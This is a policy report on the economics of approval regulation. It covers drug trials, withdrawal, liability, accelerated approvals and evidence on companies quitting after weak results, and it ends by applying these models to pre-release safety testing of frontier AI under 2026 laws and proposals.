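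They suggest estimating the belief from Phase 2 results, an option in the FDA's 2026 draft guidance, or from earlier trials of similar drugs. Phase 2 results are likely to be too favourable, because companies take forward the drugs that did best and part of a good result is luck. Earlier trials are a safer guide for a new member of an established class of drugs, but they concede that such trials provide little information about the first drug of its kind. They also argue that companies must disclose what they know before Phase 3, so the two sides can discuss the evidence until they agree. Disclosure would work less well for a company's unwritten experience with a molecule. In McClellan's model, the regulator tries to draw out this knowledge by offering a choice of approval rules.

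The welfare floor also has to bind the company after the trial starts. If an early estimate turned slightly positive, the company would want to stop and apply for approval, and a regulator that had to decide at once would agree. The regulator therefore has to refuse any application made before the agreed stopping point. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator instead has to resist asking for more evidence than it promised would be enough.

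## What changes if approval can be withdrawn later?

All the rules so far treat approval as final. Henry and colleagues allow a product to be withdrawn after approval. The applicant still pays for tests before release. After release, the belief keeps moving, possibly at a different speed, and the information is free. The product produces a gain or a loss for as long as it is on sale. If the belief falls to a third limit, the *withdrawal belief* z, the product leaves the market permanently.

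### How the option to withdraw lowers the standard

The first case is a planner who makes every decision. In the running example, a good product that stays on sale forever is worth 1 and a bad one −1.5, now including the applicant's profit. The discount rate is 0.1, the information rate of testing is 1, and a unit of testing costs 0.025. The numbers below are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas.

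If approval is final, release breaks even at a belief of 0.60. But because tests are cheap, the planner keeps testing until the belief rises to 0.93 or falls to 0.04.

If the planner can withdraw the product at no cost and learns as fast after release as before it, a bad product usually leaves the market before it has done most of its harm. For a product released when the probability that it is good is 0.60, the expected loss if it is bad falls from 1.5 to 0.30. Unlucky results also lead the planner to withdraw a few good products, so the expected benefit of a good one falls from 1 to 0.93. The expected value of releasing at 0.60 therefore rises from 0 to 0.44.

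The odds at which the planner withdraws are

break-even odds × (√(1 + 4r/μ′) − 1)/(√(1 + 4r/μ′) + 1)

where μ′ is the information rate after release. Here they are 1.5 × 0.084 = 0.126, a belief of 0.11. The planner keeps selling the product at beliefs far below 0.60, although it expects to lose by doing so at that moment, because good news may still come and it can leave at any time.

When approval can be withdrawn, release breaks even at a belief of 0.11, but the planner still tests first. At that belief, selling the product causes an expected loss of 0.12 per unit of time, while testing gives the same information for a loss of 0.025. As the belief rises, the expected loss from selling falls below the loss from testing, and the planner releases the product at 0.74.

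| Information rate after release | Withdrawal belief | Approval standard |
|---|---|---|
| Approval is final | – | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.014 | No tests; release above 0.014 |

When learning from sales is slow, the right to withdraw approval is worth little, and the standard hardly changes. At a learning rate of 10, learning about the product by selling it involves a smaller loss than learning by testing, whatever the current belief. Selling loses at most 0.15 per unit of time and provides ten times as much information as testing.

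The harm a bad product does before it is withdrawn also matters. If that harm were four times as large, the planner would withdraw a product at 0.34 instead of 0.11 and release it at 0.94 instead of 0.74. The option to withdraw would still lower the standard for release, which would be 0.98 if approval were final.

### Harm that withdrawal cannot undo

In a 2018 version of the paper, Henry and colleagues add a cost K of undoing an approval. The planner then waits longer before withdrawing a product and demands more evidence before approving it. In the example with equal learning speeds, a cost of 0.5 raises the approval standard from 0.74 to 0.88, and a cost of 1 raises it to 0.91. Once K reaches 1.5, which equals the total future harm of a bad product, withdrawal is never worthwhile and the problem becomes Wald's again, with a standard of 0.93. They mention oil drilling in sensitive areas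 and genetically modified organisms as cases where withdrawal is very costly and approval in advance is the natural tool.

K covers only the cost of getting out. Some harm happens all at once, before anyone has a reason to withdraw. An appendix to the published paper's working version deals with this case. A bad product looks like a good one until it causes an accident, which occurs at rate λ and costs D. The regulator then withdraws it. If V is the value of a good product, a bad one is worth

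V − (V + D) × λ/(λ + r)

Suppose V is 1, D is 5 and the discount rate is 0.1 a year. If accidents take ten years on average, a bad product is worth −2, and release breaks even when the regulator's belief that the product is good is 0.67. If accidents take one year on average, a bad product is worth −4.45 and the break-even belief rises to 0.82. Faster learning makes release less attractive in this case because the regulator learns that a product is bad only when it causes an accident. If D is 1,000, the break-even belief is 0.998 even if accidents take ten years on average, so the right to withdraw gives almost no reason to release a product early.

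Mergers raise a similar problem, since separating two companies is expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011), in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, note that a later review can use better information, but society bears losses in the meantime and then the cost of reversal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases where useful information appears only after the activity begins. They find that the regulator should sometimes commit not to review its decision later. The argument for a later review is weaker when reversal costs more, and stronger when the company can signal its private information.

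### Three ways to regulate the applicant

Without regulation, the applicant in Henry and colleagues' model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether or not the product is good. Henry and colleagues compare three regimes.

| Regime | Who decides on release | Who decides on withdrawal | What the applicant pays if the product is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
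| Liability | Applicant | Applicant | A fixed rate for as long as the product is on sale |
| Withdrawal regulation | Applicant | Regulator | Nothing |
| Authorisation | Regulator | Regulator | Nothing |

The applicant always decides when to give up testing. The ranking depends on the *externality*, the part of a good product's benefit that goes to people other than the applicant.

With no externality, liability alone is ideal. The applicant already receives the full benefit of a good product, so if it also pays for all the harm of a bad one, it faces the same problem as the planner.

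When others share the benefit, full liability makes the applicant too cautious. Suppose the applicant captures half the benefit in the example. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the product at a belief of 0.20 instead of 0.11. Making it liable for only half the harm can correct this, because its losses are then halved along with its gains. But it still pays the full cost of testing, so it tests too little, giving up at 0.07 instead of 0.04 and releasing at 0.61 instead of 0.74. Raising the rate would delay release but make the applicant give up even earlier. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend a lower rate for unpromising products, where giving up early is the main problem, and a higher one for promising products.

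Withdrawal regulation can remove a product at the same belief as liability would, but without charging the applicant. This makes release more profitable, so the applicant keeps testing for longer after bad results. The effect on the release date is less clear. An applicant that must withdraw when the belief falls to 0.11 has a reason to build up good results before release, so that the product stays on the market longer. If testing is cheap enough, this motive is outweighed and the product comes out sooner than under liability. In the 2018 version, liability is better than withdrawal regulation when the externality is small, and worse when it is large and the product starts out unpromising.

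Under authorisation, the applicant decides only when to stop testing. If the regulator in the example sets the planner's limits of 0.74 and 0.11, an applicant that captured the whole benefit would test down to 0.029, further than the planner's 0.036, because it bears none of the harm. An applicant that captured half the benefit would stop at 0.055, and one that captured about 79 percent would stop where the planner would. Authorisation is better than liability when the externality is above a certain size, because liability would discourage testing that is already scarce.

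A regulator that can combine all these tools should use liability only when the applicant captures more than that 79 percent. In that case, it should keep the planner's two limits and set liability just high enough to stop the excess testing. Below 79 percent, it should instead make both limits more lenient so that the applicant keeps testing after bad results.

American courts call dropping liability *preemption*, the doctrine that regulatory approval shields a company from later lawsuits. The Supreme Court accepted it for medical devices in 2008 and rejected it for drugs in 2009. The model supports preemption for drugs if their makers capture less than half of the benefit, as Nordyke and colleagues found they do on average. It is also consistent with several governments' decision to protect makers of COVID-19 vaccines from liability.

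Henry and colleagues find the expected pattern across industries. Ordinary products face liability and little regulation, while drugs face strict trials and few lawsuits. Aircraft are in between, because makers face large claims after crashes but certification of the Boeing 737 MAX took only 394 days from its first flight. Henry and colleagues judged the size of each externality themselves, so this is weak support. Drug companies' large payouts have mostly followed concealed risks, as with the painkiller Vioxx. The published model cannot represent this use of liability, because all test results in it are public.

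### Applicants that cannot pay

Liability works only if the applicant can pay. In the model, an applicant whose damages never exceed its earnings from a bad product neither tests nor withdraws it, because selling is profitable whether the product is good or bad. In the accident example, suppose the applicant captures half the value of a good product and accidents take ten years on average to occur. If it can pay at most 0.5 towards an accident that costs 5, it loses nothing on average by selling a product it knows is bad. An approval standard avoids this problem because it applies before any harm occurs.

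A cap on damages also removes the developer's reason to limit a product's use once the penalty reaches the cap. In an extension of *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the penalty for a bad technology grows with its level of development until it reaches the most the developer can pay, then stays fixed even as the harm keeps growing.

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study capped liability for a firm that has private information and must pay to learn more. Their opening example is a California judgment against the paint maker Sherwin-Williams for lead paint sold before the 1978 ban, on the ground that paint makers knew or should have known of the danger. The "should have known" standard matters because companies that were liable only for risks they knew about would have a reason not to investigate.

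*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of advanced AI, argues that liability law is not designed for harms that would bankrupt the company responsible. It also argues that negligence is hard to prove for poorly understood systems, and that companies following standard industry practice are unlikely to be found liable, so they have little reason to develop better safety methods. The proposal would still keep liability alongside approval. Henry and colleagues cite earlier work that supports such a mix when some injurers escape lawsuits or when injurers differ in wealth. Their own reason for combining the two is that liability restrains excessive testing.

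### Letting use widen as evidence accumulates

In these models, a product is on sale either to everyone or to nobody. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, proposes letting more patients get a new drug as the evidence for it grows.

Manski's planner does not know enough to put a probability on the drug being good, so it minimises the greatest possible *regret*, the welfare lost by not knowing the truth. Suppose the existing treatment cures 50 percent of patients and the new drug could cure anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Rejecting the new drug could lose 30 cures per 100 patients, and giving it to everyone could lose 10. If 75 of every 100 patients get it, the greatest loss is 7.5 cures, which occurs if the drug cures either 40 or 80 percent. The best share is the possible gain divided by the width of the range, here 30/40. If a trial narrowed the range to between 45 and 55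 percent, the share would fall to one half. If the drug could no longer be worse than the existing treatment, everyone would get it.

Manski proposes that companies run longer trials and sell limited quantities of the drug in the meantime. The proposal is meant to address two weaknesses of current trials. Many are too short to measure what patients care about, so a heart drug may win approval for lowering cholesterol without evidence that it prevents heart attacks. Later data correct some false approvals, but false rejections are usually permanent because nobody uses the rejected drug and no more data arrive. National Academies slides on the proposal describe it as second best to randomly assigning the whole patient population to the two treatments, which would provide more information.

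*Adaptive licensing* (2012) similarly argues for repeated rounds of data collection and review in place of a single decision. The blog Healthcare Economist objects that limited sales are hard to defend, because more patients should have a drug that works and nobody should have a harmful one. Manski would answer that the regulator does not yet know whether the drug works or is harmful. It is harder to dismiss the blog's other objections, that insurers may refuse to pay before full approval and that longer trials cost more.

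In Henry and colleagues' model, partial release is better than full release if a small group under close observation provides nearly as much information as a large one. If a tenth of the patients suffered a tenth of the harm and provided a tenth of the information, gathering the same evidence would cause as much harm as before and take longer. The argument for releasing an AI system in stages also relies on learning nearly as much from a small, closely observed group.

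Manski leaves out how partial approval would affect drug development, and Xu and colleagues study one such effect. Early sales give a company revenue while it runs its confirmatory trial, and help doctors get to know the drug, which raises later sales. The regulator can therefore use conditional approval to encourage a company to run a trial it otherwise wouldn't, even if the regulator expects the drug to do little good. It may limit the approval to some patients, so that the incentive is no larger than necessary. If the trial is likely to be cheap, the regulator should allow early sales only of drugs that are promising enough to justify them. In the paper's calibration, conditional approval and leniency together can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to society.

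A company that earns money from early sales while the trial runs has less reason to finish quickly if it expects bad results. Xu and colleagues note that the FDA now requires companies to start the confirmatory trial before they receive conditional approval. The benefit of a lower initial standard also depends on whether the regulator withdraws drugs that fail, and accelerated approvals offer the most direct test of that.

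## Does the record of drug approval bear the theory out?

Accelerated approvals usually rest on a change in a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, which researchers expect to predict a benefit patients would notice. Drugs that then fail their confirmatory trials have not always left the market quickly.

### What happened after lenient approvals

The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 after a trial of 463 women. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, and it stayed on sale until April 2023.

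Such a long delay removes much of the value of being able to withdraw a product. In the running example, with the discount rate of 0.1 taken as yearly, the regulator breaks even at a belief of 0.60 if approval is final. That threshold falls to 0.21 if every bad product leaves the market after two years, but only to 0.51 if bad products leave after 12 years, as Makena did. These figures, calculated for this report, assume that good products always stay on sale.

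In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The main study had 12 boys, and the approval rested on a small rise in a muscle protein that patients lack. Eight years later the company had still not finished its confirmatory trial.

Aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that succeeded in one of two trials, won accelerated approval in 2021 because it removed amyloid from the brain. In 2022 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decided to pay for it only within clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody learned whether the approval had been a mistake. This fits the model's account of quitting, because the company stopped testing after Medicare's decision had cut the value of approval. It also shows that an insurer can act as a second regulator with a higher standard.

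Adusumilli and Vemulapati cite all three drugs as approvals justified by the urgent need for treatments, despite limited evidence of benefit by the usual 5 percent standard.

Three disputed cases are weak evidence about the typical accelerated approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of the 46, or 43 percent. Some of the others may work, since a trial can miss a real benefit. But if none do, the FDA was in effect approving drugs at an average belief of 0.43 that they worked. With the example's payoffs, the regulator would break even at that belief only if bad drugs left the market within about seven years.

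The FDA also accepts surrogate endpoints without requiring this kind of follow-up. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 study in JAMA found that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. If a surrogate poorly predicts clinical benefit, such an approval applies a lower standard without the threat of withdrawal that should accompany it.

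### What a pivotal trial costs

The theory predicts that companies start more trials when the requirements get lighter. The size of the effect depends on how much a trial costs.

Companies rarely disclose what their trials cost, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten. *From Signal to Certainty*, which argues for keeping two trials for a chronic lung disease, cites a median of about $19 million for a pivotal trial, with half of all trials between $12 million and $33 million. Trials with up to 100 patients cost about $5.9 million, and those with more than 1,000 cost up to $77.2 million. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians from $19 million to $200 million. Prasad and Makary's range of $30 million to $150 million is towards the upper end of these estimates.

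Pivotal trials account for only part of the cost of developing a drug. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, estimated spending on 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median drug had direct costs of $150 million, which rose to $708 million after adding the cost of capital and of failed projects. The corresponding mean was $1.31 billion, because a few drugs were very expensive. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of $304.1 million, including failures, for start-ups that developed a biologic (a drug made from living cells) on their own, with 82.9 percent of it spent during clinical trials.

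Mulcahy and colleagues' figures suggest that requiring a second trial would raise the development cost of a typical drug by much less than the near doubling that *From Signal to Certainty* warns could happen. A $19 million trial is about an eighth of the median direct cost. A second trial would come closer to doubling the cost for a small company with few other studies.

The table, calculated for this report, shows how confident a company must be that its drug works before it will start testing. In the calculation, each trial costs $19 million, a drug that works passes 80 percent of the time and one that doesn't passes 2.5 percent of the time, and the company stops testing after a failed trial.

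| Profit from approval | Two trials required | One trial required |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 39% | 21% |
| $300 million | 11% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 3% | Any belief |

Dropping the second trial matters most for drugs with small markets, where it could lead companies to test many reasonable prospects. Among drugs worth $1 billion, it adds only those the company considers nearly hopeless.

### Do lighter requirements bring more trials?

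Prasad and Makary wrote in February 2026 that the FDA expected "a surge in drug development" in response to the one-trial default. Nobody can check this yet, because Phase 3 trials last more than three years on average. But there are reasons to expect only a modest effect.

By 2024, the FDA had mostly moved to approving new drugs on the basis of a single trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, 59 percent of approvals relied on three or more trials. In 2024, only 6 percent did, and 69 percent relied on a single trial. The paper also cites earlier work in which the share of approvals with two pivotal trials fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to about 53 percent in 2015–2017.

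Narayan and colleagues report that the average number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39, but this figure is less reliable because the averages seem to give extra weight to drugs with many registered studies. One drug with nine trials raised the 2023 average from 1.85 to 2.49. In a simple average, one drug could have that effect only if the FDA had approved about 11 drugs that year, but it approved 55.

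Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the new default changes only the FDA's policy, since the 1997 law already let it accept a single trial. The FDA already used this freedom most for cancer and rare diseases, where the table suggests the saving matters most. Prasad and Makary reply that defaults have a psychological effect of their own, and that companies were unsure when one trial would be enough.

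The new default also binds the FDA only weakly. The agency may still require a second trial if it considers a drug's mechanism unclear, or if the first trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome or had another weakness. A company that starts a trial in 2026 has to guess how FDA officials will use this discretion several years later. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Even so, a trade column in Clinical Supply Leader on 3 December 2026 advised companies to plan their drug supplies around a single trial, so at least some of the industry considers the policy credible.

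If trials do increase, it will be hard to say why. Within days of the announcement, the FDA also issued draft guidance on treatments made for individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). In September it launched its pilot programme for first trials in humans (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). American trials have also been losing ground to China (Bilodeau, *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, 2026), so part of any American increase could be trials that would otherwise have taken place abroad.

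Past data are no clearer. Narayan and colleagues note that approvals rose from 2016 to 2024 while the number of trials supporting each one fell, as the theory predicts when the standard falls. But the pandemic disrupted the middle of this period, and their study cannot separate a lower standard from better drugs or a shift towards diseases in which one trial was already normal. Companies suspended more projects after the 2007 disclosure law, but the law changed what competitors could learn as well as what testing cost. The prediction that lighter requirements bring more trials is plausible but unproven.

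### Do companies stop after weak results?

The evidence on quitting is much better. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 results on the main outcomes of 4,977 Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. They converted each result to a z-score, which measures its distance from zero effect in standard errors. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level.

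They then read the protocols of the Phase 2 trials and looked for later Phase 3 trials of the same drug in the same condition. Companies had followed up about 30 percent of the Phase 2 results in this way. They estimated that a z-score one unit higher, meaning a stronger Phase 2 result, raised the odds of a Phase 3 trial by 39 percent overall, by 50 percent at the ten largest companies and by 30 percent at the others. Secondary outcomes, which matter much less for approval, had little influence on the decision to run a Phase 3 trial.

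This supports the prediction that applicants quit after bad news. The decision to quit is less clear-cut than in the model, where every applicant with the same belief makes the same choice. Real companies differ in what else they know and what else they could do with the money.

Quitting also explains a pattern that looks like cheating. In company-funded trials, 45.7 percent of Phase 2 results were significant, compared with 70.6 percent in Phase 3. In trials by universities and public bodies, the share was about 35 percent in both phases. If companies dropped their weakest drugs after Phase 2, their Phase 3 results would look better even if they hid no failed trials and did not adjust the analysis.

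To separate the two explanations, Adda and colleagues weighted each Phase 2 result by the estimated chance that the company would continue to Phase 3. The weighted results show what Phase 3 results should look like if selection were the only cause.

| Companies | Rise in significant results from Phase 2 to Phase 3 | Left unexplained by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 21.9 points | 3.4 points |
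| All others | 25.8 points | 18.4 points |

The remainder for the largest companies is too small to distinguish from zero. For smaller companies it is large, and the number of their Phase 3 results also jumps at the 5 percent significance threshold and stays high past it. Adda and colleagues did not find, for any group, the narrow spike just past the threshold that would appear if companies had nudged borderline results over it. The jump suggests that some smaller companies left failures unreported.

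The calculation assumes that a Phase 3 trial would on average repeat the z-score of a similar Phase 2 trial. Phase 3 trials usually have more patients, which raises the z-score for the same effect, so part of the unexplained remainder may come from larger trials rather than dishonesty. But good Phase 2 results are partly luck and should weaken on repetition, so selection may explain less than the estimates suggest.

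The FDA enforces its reporting rules weakly, so unreported failures would not be surprising. Narayan and colleagues report that by 2021 the agency had issued four notices for missing results and collected none of an estimated $19 billion in potential fines. Companies posted the results of randomised trials an average of 841 days after completion in 2016 and 1,226 days in 2020, although the legal limit is one year.

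One of Adda and colleagues' findings contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which an applicant with cheaper tests persists for longer. Large companies seem to test more cheaply. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate that a month of treatment for one trial patient costs the 20 largest companies $6,176 and the others $8,501. Yet Adda and colleagues found that the largest companies continued after 25 percent of their Phase 2 results, compared with 34 percent at the others.

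Adda and colleagues attribute this to what a company gives up by continuing. A large company has many other drugs it could spend the money on, while a company with one drug may have to close if it stops. They also cite work suggesting that managers of large companies lose less personally when a project ends. If the cost of testing includes the value of the next-best project, the finding fits the model again. But this adjusts the model after the fact, and a regulator could not predict from trial budgets alone which companies will persist.

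### Do errors depend on the company and the length of testing?

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, study which products the FDA approves by mistake when companies decide when to apply. In their model, a company privately knows whether its drug is of a better or worse kind. It can run up to two public tests, each of which succeeds or fails, and after each one it may apply or withdraw. Both testing and applying cost money. The company wants to sell any drug of reasonable quality, but the regulator has a higher standard.

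Suppose better drugs help 40 percent of patients on average and worse ones 30 percent, and that each estimate carries as much weight as ten observations. One success raises the estimates to 45 and 36 percent, and two successes raise them to 50 and 42 percent. A regulator that requires an estimate of at least 41 percent would accept a better drug after one success but a worse one only after two. These numbers are chosen for this report and satisfy the model's conditions.

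After a single success, the regulator cannot tell the two kinds apart. If it approved every application, all companies with worse drugs would apply. So it approves only some, at a rate that makes those companies equally willing to apply now or test again. When tests are cheap, testing again is more attractive, so the regulator can approve early applications more often without attracting too many worse drugs. More approvals also mean more mistakes, so errors after short testing should be more common among companies with low testing costs, which Carpenter and Ting take to be the large ones.

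The effect of cost reverses after longer testing. If tests are expensive and the first one fails, a company with a worse drug will withdraw unless a later success would probably lead to approval. The regulator can then approve more freely, so errors are more common among companies with high testing costs. The model therefore predicts that, among large companies, errors increase with size after short development and decrease with size after long development.

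To test this, Carpenter and Ting measured a company's size by the number of drugs it had previously taken into human testing. They used two signs of a false approval. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious warnings that the FDA later added to the label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they recorded whether at least one highly developed country had withdrawn the drug, and 6.1 percent had been withdrawn in this way.

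| Drugs | Predicted effect of company size on errors | Added warnings | Foreign withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies, short development | More errors | More, but clear only in a sample of 18 drugs | No clear effect |
| Large companies, long development | Fewer errors | Fewer | Fewer |
| Smaller companies | None | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The reversal for long development appears in both sets of data, and few people would have predicted it without the model. The support is still fragile, because the estimates for large companies with long development are only about 1.8 to 2.6 times their standard errors. In the withdrawal data, a typical increase in company size goes with a drop of 9 percentage points in the withdrawal rate, which is 97 percent of the rate in that group. It is hard to believe that company size alone could nearly eliminate withdrawals.

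Other explanations also fit the evidence. Carpenter and Ting compare each company with itself at different times, so their measure of size also reflects experience, and companies may get better at developing difficult drugs as they gain it. A company's later drugs have also had less time to be withdrawn, and the withdrawal test adjusts for this only with an indicator for drugs submitted after 1992.

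The FDA may also treat familiar companies differently. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They attribute large companies' faster approvals mainly to the agency's familiarity with those companies and its tendency to favour the first drugs for a disease.

Carpenter and Ting also tested the effect of application costs. A company that applies despite a high cost signals confidence in its drug, so the regulator approves more readily and makes more mistakes. A 1992 law charged companies a fee but promised faster reviews, which were worth far more to them than the fee. Shorter reviews were associated with fewer errors in all four of Carpenter and Ting's estimates, although the link was clear in only two.

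The same law also set deadlines for the FDA's reviews. In later work, Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that these drugs were not inherently riskier, and that the researchers attributed the problems to the law's effect on the FDA's decisions. Cheaper applications may therefore have reduced errors while rushed reviews increased them. None of the models in this report gives the regulator a deadline.

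It is still unclear whether slow approvals are more often mistakes, as McClellan predicts. Carpenter and Ting had development times and withdrawals for over a thousand drugs, but they used the development times only to divide the sample. Comparing the error rates of quick and slow approvals in their data would be a larger test than the one in McClellan's draft.

### One significance level for every disease

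Under the theory, the approval standard should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but the FDA has mostly used the same standard for all drugs. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) notes that nobody wrote this rule down. The FDA and companies came to interpret the "substantial evidence" required by the 1962 law as two randomised trials, each significant at the 5 percent level. The 5 percent includes chance results in both directions, so a useless drug looks effective in 2.5 percent of trials.

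The best significance level for a trial depends on how harmful a false approval is compared with a false rejection. Suppose half of all drugs entering a trial are good, and the trial is large enough to detect 80 percent of them at the 2.5 percent level. By this report's calculation, the level that minimises expected harm is 1.4 percent if a false approval is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, 8 percent if the two are equally harmful, and 28 percent if a false rejection is ten times as harmful, as it might be for a fatal disease with no treatment.

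Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat made this calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using US data on the death and disability each causes. They put the best significance level at roughly 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and at a little over 1 percent for prostate cancer. These are about ten times and about half the usual level. By this measure, the FDA is much too strict with some diseases and slightly too lax with others.

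Their approach takes the drugs entering trials as given, but in models of persuasion, companies' decisions to run trials depend on the approval standard. At a significance level of 25 percent, a company that knew its drug was useless would profit from a $19 million trial whenever approval was worth more than $76 million. A lenient level for pancreatic cancer would therefore attract useless drugs, and the average drug entering trials would be less likely to work. Allowing for this response, the best level is probably stricter than their estimate, but still well above 2.5 percent if companies have other reasons not to test drugs they know are useless.

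The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials would make it easier to vary the standard, because a company and the agency could choose how probable it must be that a drug works, depending on the disease. Adusumilli and Vemulapati give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which the FDA authorised after its trial showed a probability above 99.5 percent that efficacy exceeded 30 percent. They say it remains unclear how to choose such thresholds, and that a single threshold for all products is unlikely to be best. The European Medicines Agency has promised a draft paper on Bayesian trials by 2027.

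### Predictions without a direct test

The central prediction of Henry and Ottaviani's model is that a stricter standard makes applicants quit sooner. Adda and colleagues show how companies respond to results, but not how that response changes with the standard. The one-trial default makes it possible to test this. If the prediction is right, companies in fields where the FDA used to want two trials should now go on to Phase 3 after weaker Phase 2 results. Cancer could serve as a comparison, because single trials were already normal there. Researchers could reuse Adda and colleagues' method of linking trials, although the first useful data are probably a few years away.

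False rejections are harder to study, since there is almost no evidence of whether an abandoned drug would have worked. Carpenter and Ting looked for drugs that the United States had rejected and other countries used successfully, but found too few to analyse, because most drugs approved abroad eventually win American approval. They suggest measuring delay instead. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of human testing, companies had submitted 2,789 to the FDA. The rest were abandoned or in limbo, and nobody knows how many of them were good.

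There is no direct test of the value of commitment either. To measure that value, researchers would have to know what standard the FDA would have applied if it had not committed to one in advance. Announcements such as the 2018 change for Alzheimer's drugs show only what the agency said it would do.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, derive a further prediction from Carpenter and Ting's model. A company that needs approval produces more information about its product than it would without regulation, and users buy more of the product because they can rely on that information. Dietary supplements, which Americans can buy without FDA approval, are a poor comparison for testing this, because few have patents and their makers would have little reason to pay for large trials even if the law treated them like drugs.

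## What would an approval standard do to AI developers' safety testing?

AI developers in the United States can release a model without first getting a regulator's approval, so there is no record of testing under an approval standard to compare with the theory, as there is for drugs. Predicting the effects of such a standard requires checking which assumptions of Henry and Ottaviani's model fit AI and changing the ones that don't.

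### What the law requires in late 2026

Three states regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's law took effect in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports.

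Illinois has a similar law that also requires large developers, from 2028, to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that they may do so when they release the model. None of the three laws sets how much evidence of safety a model needs or requires a regulator's permission to release it.

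Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It creates a threshold, which the director of the National Security Agency sets with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, but only to identify the models the government wants to see. In Europe, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out, the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The Act does not make release depend on a regulator's approval either.

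Some proposals would go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and government power to block risky training. The proposal is at an early stage, and a law would still have to settle how much evidence is enough.

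The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a weaker design, in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. CAISI could ask for evidence but would have no approval standard. A developer would gain from any delay by CAISI, because it could release its model without a verdict if CAISI missed a deadline.

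### Arguments for and against an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), define approval regulation as a minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them. Carpenter also co-wrote the earlier studies of errors in drug approval. He and Ezell are sceptical of copying the FDA, arguing that the regulated product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and that the risks may spread from one place to others.

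*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, makes the most detailed case for an approval standard. It models its process on aircraft certification. A developer planning a training run above some large amount of computation would need authorisation before starting. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and issue a licence with conditions. Salvador argues that this suits AI because there are few frontier models and developers build them in similar stages.

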